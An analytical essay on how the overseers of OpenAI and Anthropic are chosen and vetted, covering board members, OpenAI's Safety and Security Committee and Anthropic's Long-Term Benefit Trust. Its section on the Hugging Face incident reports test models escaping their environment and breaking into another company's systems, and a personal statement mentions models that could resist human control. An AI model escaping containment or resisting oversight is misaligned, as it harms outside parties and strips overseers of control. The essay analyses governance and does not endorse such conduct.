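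Anyone checking would also have found that Summers caused outrage as president of Harvard in 2005 by suggesting that innate differences held women back in mathematics and science. He apologised, and left the presidency in 2006. This was common knowledge, and the temperament that worried Smith may have been too. The negotiators accepted these risks because they needed someone both sides would tolerate.

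OpenAI was close to collapse on 21 November, which was a good excuse for not doing a full check on Summers then. But he served for two years, and the board could have completed an ordinary check in the first few months and asked him to leave if it found something serious.

The episode is some evidence of poor judgment, since Summers himself called his decision to keep communicating with Epstein "misguided". It is much weaker evidence of how he performed as an overseer. The exchange that Metz describes concerned public attitudes to sexual harassment allegations, and someone who is reckless about a friendship may still be careful about corporate decisions. The main lesson for vetting is about reputation, because OpenAI wanted Summers partly for his standing with powerful people, and he lost that standing within days.

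### Simo's move into management

Simo joined the board in March 2024 to help oversee Altman, and in 2025 she went to work for him as the executive in charge of OpenAI's applications.

A background check on Simo in 2024 could not have found a job offer that OpenAI had not yet made. An interviewer could have asked whether she would consider working for the company, but an honest "no" would not have bound her a year later. Her experience running a large consumer technology company, which made her attractive as a director, did suggest that OpenAI might want to hire her, because it was a fast-growing consumer technology company itself.

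This matters even if a director never changes jobs, because anyone who hopes for a senior post at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive. There is no evidence that this affected Simo's votes, and her appointment may simply show that Altman had come to respect her. But the problem is predictable, so OpenAI could bar directors from taking jobs at the company for a year or two after they leave the board. Anthropic might consider the same rule, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from its trust into its management in 2026. The rule would put off some good candidates, though probably not those near the end of their careers.

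### Directors' business interests

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critique from October 2026, alleges a pattern of self-dealing. It cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owned shares. It also objects that Sierra, the company Taylor runs, is a business partner of OpenAI. By its count, Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

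Altman's largest disputed holding is in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that is expected to supply electricity to OpenAI's data centres. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about it at the trial and put his share at about a third of the company, worth around $1.6 billion. Altman denied misleading anyone at OpenAI and testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

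Owning shares in a supplier is not misconduct in itself, but it becomes a problem if the owner didn't disclose the holding or took part in the decision, or if OpenAI got unfair terms. OpenAI said in March 2024, well before it signed the Cerebras contract, that it had strengthened its conflict of interest policy. It is now partly up to officials to determine whether its directors followed that policy. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

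A candidate's financial interests are among the easiest things to check, but the check goes out of date. A shareholding that is harmless when a director joins can become a conflict when OpenAI signs a contract with the company years later, so directors have to keep disclosing their interests throughout their terms. This is harder with successful technology executives, because they tend to own stakes in many technology companies.

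The critics also object to the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025, in which nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on the board of the company the Foundation controls. Taylor has defended this structure as a way to keep "mission-focused governance" at the centre of OpenAI. But the Foundation's strongest power is to replace the company's directors, and nine of the 11 people voting on whether to use it would be deciding on their own seats or those of close colleagues.

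### Seasoned executives or AI safety experts

At the trial, Nadella called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Musk's lawyer asked him why none of the board candidates he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep it from collapsing.

WilmerHale found that the old directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Seligman helped defend President Clinton during his impeachment and managed the aftermath of the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. She would probably have insisted on a plan for the day after the announcement.

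Some of the new directors also have experience relevant to safety. Desmond-Hellmann led the development of cancer drugs at the biotechnology company Genentech, where people must decide from incomplete evidence whether a drug is safe enough to give to patients. Vince was once chief risk officer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. These jobs resemble deciding whether to release a model more than running a foundation or a bank does. A selection panel could have asked both candidates about specific decisions they made in these jobs, including ones they regretted.

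Critics of the new board doubt that general experience is enough. The board formed after the crisis had no independent director who specialised in AI safety until Kolter joined in August 2024, so its members depended heavily on management to interpret test results. Besides expertise, they needed the diligence to check what management told them. Helen Toner discovered the missing safety approvals for GPT-4 by checking what Altman had told her. A diligent executive who understood why the approvals mattered could have done the same.

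Executives may also be reluctant to confront a successful chief executive. Olson (2026) argued in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the new directors were pressing OpenAI harder for investor returns and were unlikely to dismiss Altman again. This is a columnist's opinion, and a board can have good reasons for keeping its chief executive. But if Nadella and Altman wanted directors who would keep OpenAI stable, they were selecting for people who would hesitate to do anything disruptive. That caution lowers the risk of a bungled dismissal but also makes the directors more likely to delay a necessary one.

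OpenAI's 11-member board has room for both kinds of experience and now includes some of each. However, the two AI safety specialists, Kolter and Christiano, are the only Foundation directors who do not also sit on the company's board. That makes them more independent of the business, but it also means neither has a vote on the company's board.

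## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have a vote on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop OpenAI's company from releasing a model, but they have no vote on the company's board. Two state attorneys general have set written conditions for who may lead the committee. Those conditions show what public officials chose to check about an overseer and what they left to OpenAI.

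### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, six months after the crisis. According to OpenAI (2024), its only task was to make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor led it, and its members included Sam Altman and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. The committee must have been well informed, but several of its members were reviewing their own work.

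In September 2024, OpenAI's board made the Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee, with Zico Kolter as chair and Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a launch until the company has dealt with their concerns. The new committee was more independent of Sam Altman, but it no longer included the employees who knew the models best.

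### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, in return for about 20 commitments. They were involved because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

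The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the SSC under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In it, OpenAI also promises the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the SSC's members and the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.

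Four of the commitments concern the overseers themselves.

| Condition | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's | Independence from the business | The SSC's other members can sit on both boards |
| Within a year, a second Foundation director serves only on the Foundation's board | Independence from the business | This director need not know about AI or join the SSC |
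| Most of the PBC's directors are independent | Independence from management | The PBC's board decides who counts as independent |
| Directors on both boards attend annual training on their duties to each | Loyalty to the mission | The PBC's own compliance officer helps to teach it |

Keeping the committee's chair, Kolter, off the PBC's board protects him from removal by shareholders. Under the PBC's charter, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of its directors in any 12 months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics. Shareholders have no such power over the Foundation's directors, so Kolter can block a profitable launch without risking his seat.

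The protection is incomplete, because in November 2025 the SSC's three other members sat on both boards. The Foundation will also receive additional shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The members are not allowed to take this financial interest into account, but it is hard to check whether they do.

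### Competence and judgment

None of the four conditions requires a director to understand a safety evaluation or to have made good decisions under pressure. The attorneys general did accept Kolter, since the memorandum names him as the SSC's first chair after the restructuring, but they set no standard for his successor. If he resigned, OpenAI could comply by appointing any Foundation director who was not on the PBC's board.

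There are good reasons for this. Anyone can check whether a person sits on two boards, but officials who certified a director's judgment would take over part of the board's job and might favour candidates who shared their politics. Still, Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to help analyse the deal. The published conditions include no similar outside check on the people who would run the committee.

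The conditions therefore rule out some unsuitable candidates but do not help much in choosing among the rest. A retired executive who has no ties to OpenAI but does not understand its models would meet all four.

### Why OpenAI chose Kolter

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he joined the board in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) cited his research on making AI models robust, so that they behave reliably when someone tries to manipulate them. He developed early methods for building models with guaranteed robustness. In 2023 his team showed that automated techniques could get past the safeguards of large language models.

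This is better evidence than a list of senior positions because it resembles part of the job. An SSC member has to ask whether a safeguard that works in the company's tests would survive a determined attacker, and Kolter has attacked safeguards himself. It is weaker evidence of how he would decide whether to hold up a launch. The SSC's chair has to weigh a safeguard's failure against the consequences of delay as a deadline approaches, whereas a researcher can publish the failure and leave that decision to others.

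Kolter's other roles deserved some questions. OpenAI's announcement listed him as chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, an AI security startup. AI developers are natural customers for such a startup, so OpenAI should have asked about Gray Swan's clients. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that Kolter had also known OpenAI's founders well enough to attend the launch party in 2015.

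Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter "seems like a good choice". Calvin had little reason to flatter OpenAI, which had sent a subpoena to his home. But he was commenting on Kolter's background, and added that nobody yet knew whether the directors would take the new commitments seriously.

### Why OpenAI chose Christiano

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, more than three years after OpenAI first considered him as a director. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

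The OpenAI Foundation gave unusually specific reasons for appointing Christiano. It described him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Taylor praised his "technical judgment", which an overseer needs, but the announcement gave no example of a decision in which he had shown it.

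Christiano also kept his government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that evaluates advanced AI models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. This is sensible, since he would otherwise be helping the government examine OpenAI and its competitors while overseeing OpenAI. But the agency loses his help with the work he knows best.

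Christiano's recusal covers only one of his two roles. The SSC may have to discuss how OpenAI should respond to a government evaluation, and the announcement includes no rule about whether he would take part. His government work may also have given him confidential information about rival models, which he could not properly use on the committee.

### Christiano's own reasons

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and he gave probabilities for this risk. He argued that AI may soon automate AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next, while developers still train models to pursue rewards in ways that could make the models resist human control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level,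 but he was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The statement is more useful for vetting him than his list of past jobs, because it sets out what he believes, why, and how uncertain he is, so a panel could question him on each step. It also shows that he was willing to criticise the company on the day he joined.

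A panel should also have asked about the opposite danger. Someone who thinks catastrophe may be near could be too quick to delay a low-risk model, or could approve a dangerous one to keep his influence for a more important decision later. Nothing in the statement suggests that Christiano would do either, but strong beliefs about the stakes do not show how a person will weigh the evidence about a particular model.

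### The timing of the appointment

*OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment a last-minute step that did the bare minimum. It also said the appointment looked like a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices and seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who served only on the Foundation's board.

They may be right about the motive, but OpenAI did more than the minimum. It could have met the condition by asking a sitting director to leave the PBC's board. Instead it brought in a safety specialist and put him on the SSC, much as Not For Private Gain had recommended in November 2025. A company that wanted only good publicity could have found someone less likely to write that the company was not on track. Even if the people who appointed Christiano chose the timing cynically, that is very weak evidence about how well he will do the job.

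### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. But in May 2026 he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and this had also held up a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, reports that he said there had been no pushback.

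The testimony shows that the committee uses its power, which critics could not have known before, but not whether it uses that power well. Kolter's quoted remarks did not identify the models, the concerns or the length of the delays. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to cause them much trouble.

Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require the SSC to record its important decisions in writing when it makes them. Even if the record stayed confidential, someone could use it to judge the members by what they knew at the time.

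OpenAI decided in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but this is not clear evidence of the committee's influence. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributed the decision to OpenAI, which leaves open whether the committee insisted on it, agreed to it or only heard about it.

The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide when a model is safe to release, is an easier part of the SSC's remit to inspect. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the published version dated from April 2025. It still did not mention that the SSC belonged to the Foundation or could halt a model that had passed the framework's tests.

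OpenAI may have reviewed its main safety document on schedule and left it unchanged, and by then it had announced that it was rewriting the document. But the committee's members needed no technical expertise to notice that the document misdescribed their committee. This is a small failure, and one of the few that outsiders can see.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its work. It also announced that it would rewrite its safety framework, partly in response to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

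The SSC's best-known power, its power over model releases, would not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI had not yet tried to release the models. The committee's mandate also covers development, so it could in principle have objected to how the company tested them. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval, and outsiders do not know which testing decisions need its consent.

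Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone told the SSC about earlier failures to contain the models, and whether the committee took part in the decisions that led to the incident. Employees had noticed warning signs weeks before, and OpenAI had resumed testing after fixing one of the problems. If the committee knew and did not object, that would be evidence against its members' judgment. If nobody told it, the fault may lie with managers, or with members who had not insisted on being told.

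OpenAI's defense is that it disclosed the incident, published a technical report and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, conduct their own investigation. It also said that the SSC would oversee its internal investigation. That is a normal task for the committee, but it would be awkward if members had known about the earlier failures, because they would be overseeing an inquiry into their own decisions. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, so the public may eventually learn more about the committee's role.

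### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026 the SSC received an open letter from Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three argued that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

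They denied leaking information to the press and said their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs. Wang could see an executive's email because OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. They wrote that she had asked the company to remove the access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

These denials suggest what OpenAI may have held against them. A company that trains powerful models has good reason to stop leaks and control who reads its executives' email. OpenAI may also have had reasons for the dismissals that the three did not know or did not mention, so their letter alone is not enough to determine who was right.

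But the SSC cannot treat the dispute as an ordinary personnel matter. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with the company's safety teams, and that contact is much less useful if employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly. A careful member would want to see the evidence for the dismissals and talk to the remaining colleagues without their managers present.

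Korbak and colleagues recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to drop the assessors.

On 16 November 2026 four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began evaluating the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme has protocols for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. This substantially answers the first recommendation, and it could give the SSC a source of information other than management, provided the assessors can take their findings directly to the committee.

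### Whether part-time members can do the job

Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that part-time directors alone could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees working on fast-changing technology. It called for full-time staff and consulting experts. A second Not For Private Gain document, ten months later, found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Calvin, who helped write both documents, had told O'Brien that his optimism about Kolter depended on whether the committee could hire staff.

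OpenAI may have given the SSC support without announcing it. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to the company's research, models and employees, free of charge, whenever it reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So the committee has a strong claim to the company's help as long as the Foundation's board is willing to press it, though most of that board's members also sit on the PBC's board.

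Taylor's testimony at the trial gives some reason for doubt. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the PBC does the research "and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That was a reasonable answer to a question about research rather than oversight. But a chair who thinks of the Foundation mainly as a grant-maker may not see why it needs its own people to check on the company.

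A committee's chance of hearing about problems could matter more than its members' judgment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committee has a 40% chance of learning of a problem in time and, if it does, a 90% chance of making the right decision. If preventing a disaster requires both, the committee succeeds 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). Replacing its members with people who never make a mistake would raise this to only 40%. Keeping the members and hiring staff who double the committee's chance of learning of the problem would raise it to 72%.

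Information and judgment are less separate than the example suggests, because members with good judgment also find out more. Helen Toner had no staff when she checked Altman's claim about GPT-4's safety approvals. Unlike Toner, the SSC can refuse to finish a review until managers produce the data, because the company needs its approval. Kolter's testimony suggests it has often done so.

That works for releases, which managers have to bring to the committee, but not for problems that nobody brings to it. Kolter can attend the PBC's board meetings and receive the safety information that its directors get, but he cannot learn from that information what managers have left out or failed to notice.

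The Hugging Face incident shows that giving the SSC its own staff could help only to a limited extent. Not For Private Gain, citing Reuters, notes that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and SSC staff could not have passed on what the company did not know. But some employees had seen the models communicating in unexpected ways as early as May, without understanding how serious it was. A full-time investigator who talked to those employees every week might have told Kolter, but might also have missed the significance.

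Where the staff come from also matters. Employees on loan from the company know its systems but may later need promotions from the managers they are checking. People hired by the Foundation would be freer to criticise but take longer to learn how the models work. The SSC probably needs some of each.

Members' time is also limited. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company and Christiano has his government post. Whoever appoints members should ask candidates how many hours a week they can give, including during an emergency. A candidate who accepts the seat without asking about staff, access to employees and how quickly the committee hears about incidents has probably not thought hard enough about the job.

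## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike the members of OpenAI's safety committee, trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no general power to stop a model's release. They elect directors, and the directors supervise the managers who build and release Claude. Anthropic's 2026 share filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The arrangement works only if the trustees choose directors well. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

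### Choosing the people who choose directors

The remaining trustees fill vacant seats on the trust "in consultation with" Anthropic. In Anthropic's announcement of his 2025 appointment, Richard Fontaine mentioned conversations with chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has not explained in its announcements whether it can block a candidate or only comment on one.

The trustees then elect directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it planned for the trust to elect a growing share of the board, reaching a majority within four years. The trust now has four of the seven seats. Anthropic's seven co-founders control elections for the other three through a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote.

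Vetting is harder when the people chosen will mainly choose other people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test for trustees has a correlation of 0.5 with how well they pick directors, and that their skill at picking has a correlation of 0.5 with how well those directors perform. If the test has no other connection with the directors' performance, its correlation with that performance is only 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). A trustee who scored in the top half would have about a 58% chance of picking a director who performs in the top half. If directors took an equally good test, one who scored in the top half would have about a 67% chance of performing in the top half.

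It is therefore worth asking prospective trustees whom they have hired or promoted, and how well those people did. When Anthropic announced the appointments of Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, it described their careers at length but did not mention how well they had chosen people.

Trustees occasionally need technical knowledge too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the dangers of its models. The chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the board and the trust must both approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks other developers' systems already pose. Trustees should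 be wary of this argument, because every developer can make it about the others.

### The search for the first five

Anthropic had planned an outside body since 2021, when it included a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time before then to improve the legal structure and consider candidates.

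In its year-long search for the first trustees, Anthropic's board looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI, including its risks, benefits and effects on society. An interviewer can test understanding by asking a candidate to explain how a model might become dangerous and what evidence would show it. Character is easier to check with former colleagues, since few candidates will disclose their own dishonesty. Thoughtfulness is the vaguest of the three. It overlaps with judgment, but a thoughtful person may still be unable to decide before the evidence is complete.

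Anthropic did not explain how it had assessed any of this. It did not say how many people it considered, who interviewed them, whether they all answered the same questions or whether anyone checked references. A year is a long time to search, and the board may have been very thorough, but the length alone doesn't show that the interviewers could tell a good trustee from a merely impressive one.

### Nine trustees in just over three years

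| Trustee | Served | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 to present | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organisation |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity |
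| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to present | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Former justice of the California Supreme Court |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to present | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to present | Astrophysicist at Harvard University |

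Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the month Fontaine joined. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano left in April 2024. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Based on these dates, the trust has not filled all five of its seats since Matheny left, and it had only three members for the 14 months before Fontaine joined.

The trustees' backgrounds have changed since 2023. That year, three of the five ran charities, and Christiano was a leading AI safety researcher. The four trustees in October 2026 came from global health, foreign policy, economics and physics. Anthropic's share filing still lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but no AI safety specialist has joined since Christiano left. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

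That may be enough for electing directors, since a trustee can recognise a diligent director without knowing how to train a model, but it is less satisfactory for the risk reports. Stubbs is the trustee best equipped to learn that part of the job. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, sits on a scientific panel that advises the US government on defence, and has written about whether AI-assisted research is reproducible, Kahn reported.

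The reasons Anthropic gives for its choices have also changed. When Bernanke joined, Shah told Anthropic that the standard for trustees was "expertise, independence, and sound judgment". Judgment is now an explicit requirement, but "expertise" is much broader than the deep understanding of AI that the board wanted in 2023. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence even when it went against the prevailing view in his field. Her praise is more useful than a list of jobs he has held, because it points to an episode the trustees could examine. They could ask Stubbs what he believed before the data came in, and ask his former colleagues how quickly he changed his mind.

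### Four directors and an empty seat

The trust has elected four directors, one of whom has left.

| Director | Joined | Background | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | 2024 | Co-founder of the data software company Confluent | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Early 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, White House official | Safety and risk committee |
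| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Safety and risk committee |

Shah said in January 2026 that Kreps and Hastings had strengthened Anthropic's governance, but gave no example. Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) infers by elimination that the trust must have elected him.

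The case for Narasimhan was more specific. Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, and compared this with getting powerful technology to people safely. The comparison is partly sound, because a drug company's chief executive regularly has to decide whether incomplete trial results justify continuing. But a government regulator also checks every medicine before patients can buy it, so the approvals are partly evidence of the regulator's judgment. The trustees would have learned more by asking about drugs that Narasimhan had stopped.

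The trust has been slow to use its powers. It was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Kreps did not join until 2024. It is hard to tell from the 2023 announcement how many seats the trust left empty after that, because Anthropic did not list the dates and fundraising milestones that determined the trust's growing share of the board. Narasimhan's arrival on 14 April 2026 gave the trust's directors a majority, about a year before the four-year limit.

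The directors elected by the trust kept their majority for less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter in force in early October, loops found, the chief executive would break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The empty seat therefore moved the deciding vote from the trust's directors to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom they were supposed to supervise.

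During those months, Anthropic filed draft documents for its public share offering and amended its charter. There is no evidence that the directors disagreed about either step, and they may have voted unanimously. But the trust exists for occasions when directors do disagree, and they are obviously more likely to disagree when the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Five months is a long time for the trust to go without a majority that took three years to get, but the trustees had some excuse. They were also looking for new trustees, and a hasty appointment could have done more damage than a vacancy. Still, any director may resign at short notice, so the trust could keep a list of people it has already interviewed.

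### Cuéllar's seven months as a trustee

Cuéllar joined the trust on 21 January 2026. In August he left it to run Anthropic's policy work and its relations with governments.

He does not seem to have planned this. According to Anthropic (2026), when he became a trustee he had already arranged to return to Stanford University in July to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. If an interviewer had asked him in January about his plans, he would probably have mentioned Stanford.

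Anthropic said it appointed him for his experience in courts, universities and three presidential administrations, and because its work with governments is important. Daniela Amodei praised his "sound judgment". About his move from the trust to the company, Anthropic said only that he had stepped down as a trustee and that the trust would choose a successor under its normal process. It did not disclose when it began discussing the job with him, or whether he recused himself from the trust's decisions during those discussions.

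In its announcements, Anthropic has said that trustees in office hold no equity, do not share in profits and receive pay only for their time. The announcements mention no limit on trustees working for the company after they leave. This weakens the ban on equity, because technology companies usually pay senior executives partly in shares.

Cuéllar was one of three trustees when the trust elected Narasimhan, and one of four when it announced Bernanke's appointment. He now works for Anthropic, whose board includes a director he helped choose and whose trust includes a trustee he helped recruit. Nothing suggests that he favoured management in either decision, and both appointees would be plausible choices for any trust. But without a public record of the trustees' discussions, outsiders cannot tell whether his independence weakened before he left.

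Managers cannot dismiss a trustee who asks awkward questions, but they can offer that person a better job at the company, which would remove them from the trust. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this to Cuéllar, who is obviously qualified for his new post. The possibility matters more for a future trustee whom the company wants to remove.

A one-year waiting period would have kept Cuéllar out of management until August 2027, and it would slow any attempt to hire away a critic. The delay would have hurt Anthropic, which wanted an experienced person for urgent work, but other people could have done that work, and doubt about a trustee's independence is very hard to remove once it arises. The same rule would suit OpenAI's directors.

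The rule would need to cover paid consulting as well as employment, and the company should not be able to waive it, since the company is the one that wants to hire. Trustees should also have to tell their colleagues as soon as job discussions begin, and then stop voting. That requirement would deter fewer candidates than a ban and would address the most dangerous period, when a trustee is negotiating with the managers while still in office.

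### Why a self-renewing trust might work

Anthropic justifies the trust by pointing to the risks its products pose to people who have no contract with the company. Customers and suppliers can demand better terms if the products put them at risk, but the general public cannot. Stockholders can profit if a dangerous model turns out well and can lose no more than their investment if it does not, so someone with no shares is in a better position to weigh the harm to everyone else.

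The trust's power to elect directors could matter in a takeover bid. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's 2022 offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because the price was so high. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse, but if stockholders elected all of them, they might lose their seats for doing so. Directors elected by the trust answer to trustees who would gain nothing from the sale.

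Letting trustees choose their successors extends this protection over time, because an investor cannot buy a seat on the trust and a chief executive cannot simply appoint an ally.

Many charities and private universities also have boards that choose their own new members, as did OpenAI's nonprofit before its board deadlocked in 2023. No Anthropic employees sit on the company's trust, so managers cannot deadlock it with their votes.

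The drawback of letting trustees choose their successors is that they are likely to choose people who overlook the same things they do, and no electorate will correct them. Anthropic's trustees have at least not chosen people like themselves. Shah is the only one of the original five who remains, and the newcomers have very different careers. But choosing such varied people also left the trust without an AI safety specialist, and nobody outside it had the power to prevent that.

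### The company's influence over its overseers

Critics can fairly object that the trust has never been fully self-renewing, since the company has helped choose every trustee. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the original trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

A company is unlikely to give up control of its board to people it knows nothing about, and its managers may know things about a candidate for trustee that the current trustees don't. Consulting the managers becomes a problem if the trustees avoid anyone the managers might find difficult. Anthropic could ease this worry by publishing how many candidates it has objected to and how the trustees responded, without naming anyone.

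One-year terms make the problem worse because an outspoken trustee needs colleagues' support every year, though they also make it easier to drop a trustee who never reads the papers. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms" and published warm remarks from both about the company. They may have wanted to leave after more than two years, but outsiders can't tell a voluntary departure from a decision not to renew someone's term.

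A single term of perhaps five years, with removal only for misconduct or neglect, would protect a dissenting trustee much better. It would also keep a well-meaning trustee with poor judgment in office longer, so the vetting would have to be better. The longer term still seems preferable, since the trust's purpose is to be independent of the company.

### What the share filing disclosed

For three years, the most common complaint about the trust was its secrecy. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque and said its terms were undisclosed.

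That complaint went out of date four days later, when Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its application to sell shares. The application also contained a proposed new charter. Anthropic should have published the agreement much earlier, as loops had urged, because the public, whom the trust is meant to benefit, could not check the trust's powers without it.

The new charter limits the trust's majority. 凤凰网 reports that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore freely choose only three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders, and shares control of the seat that decides the majority.

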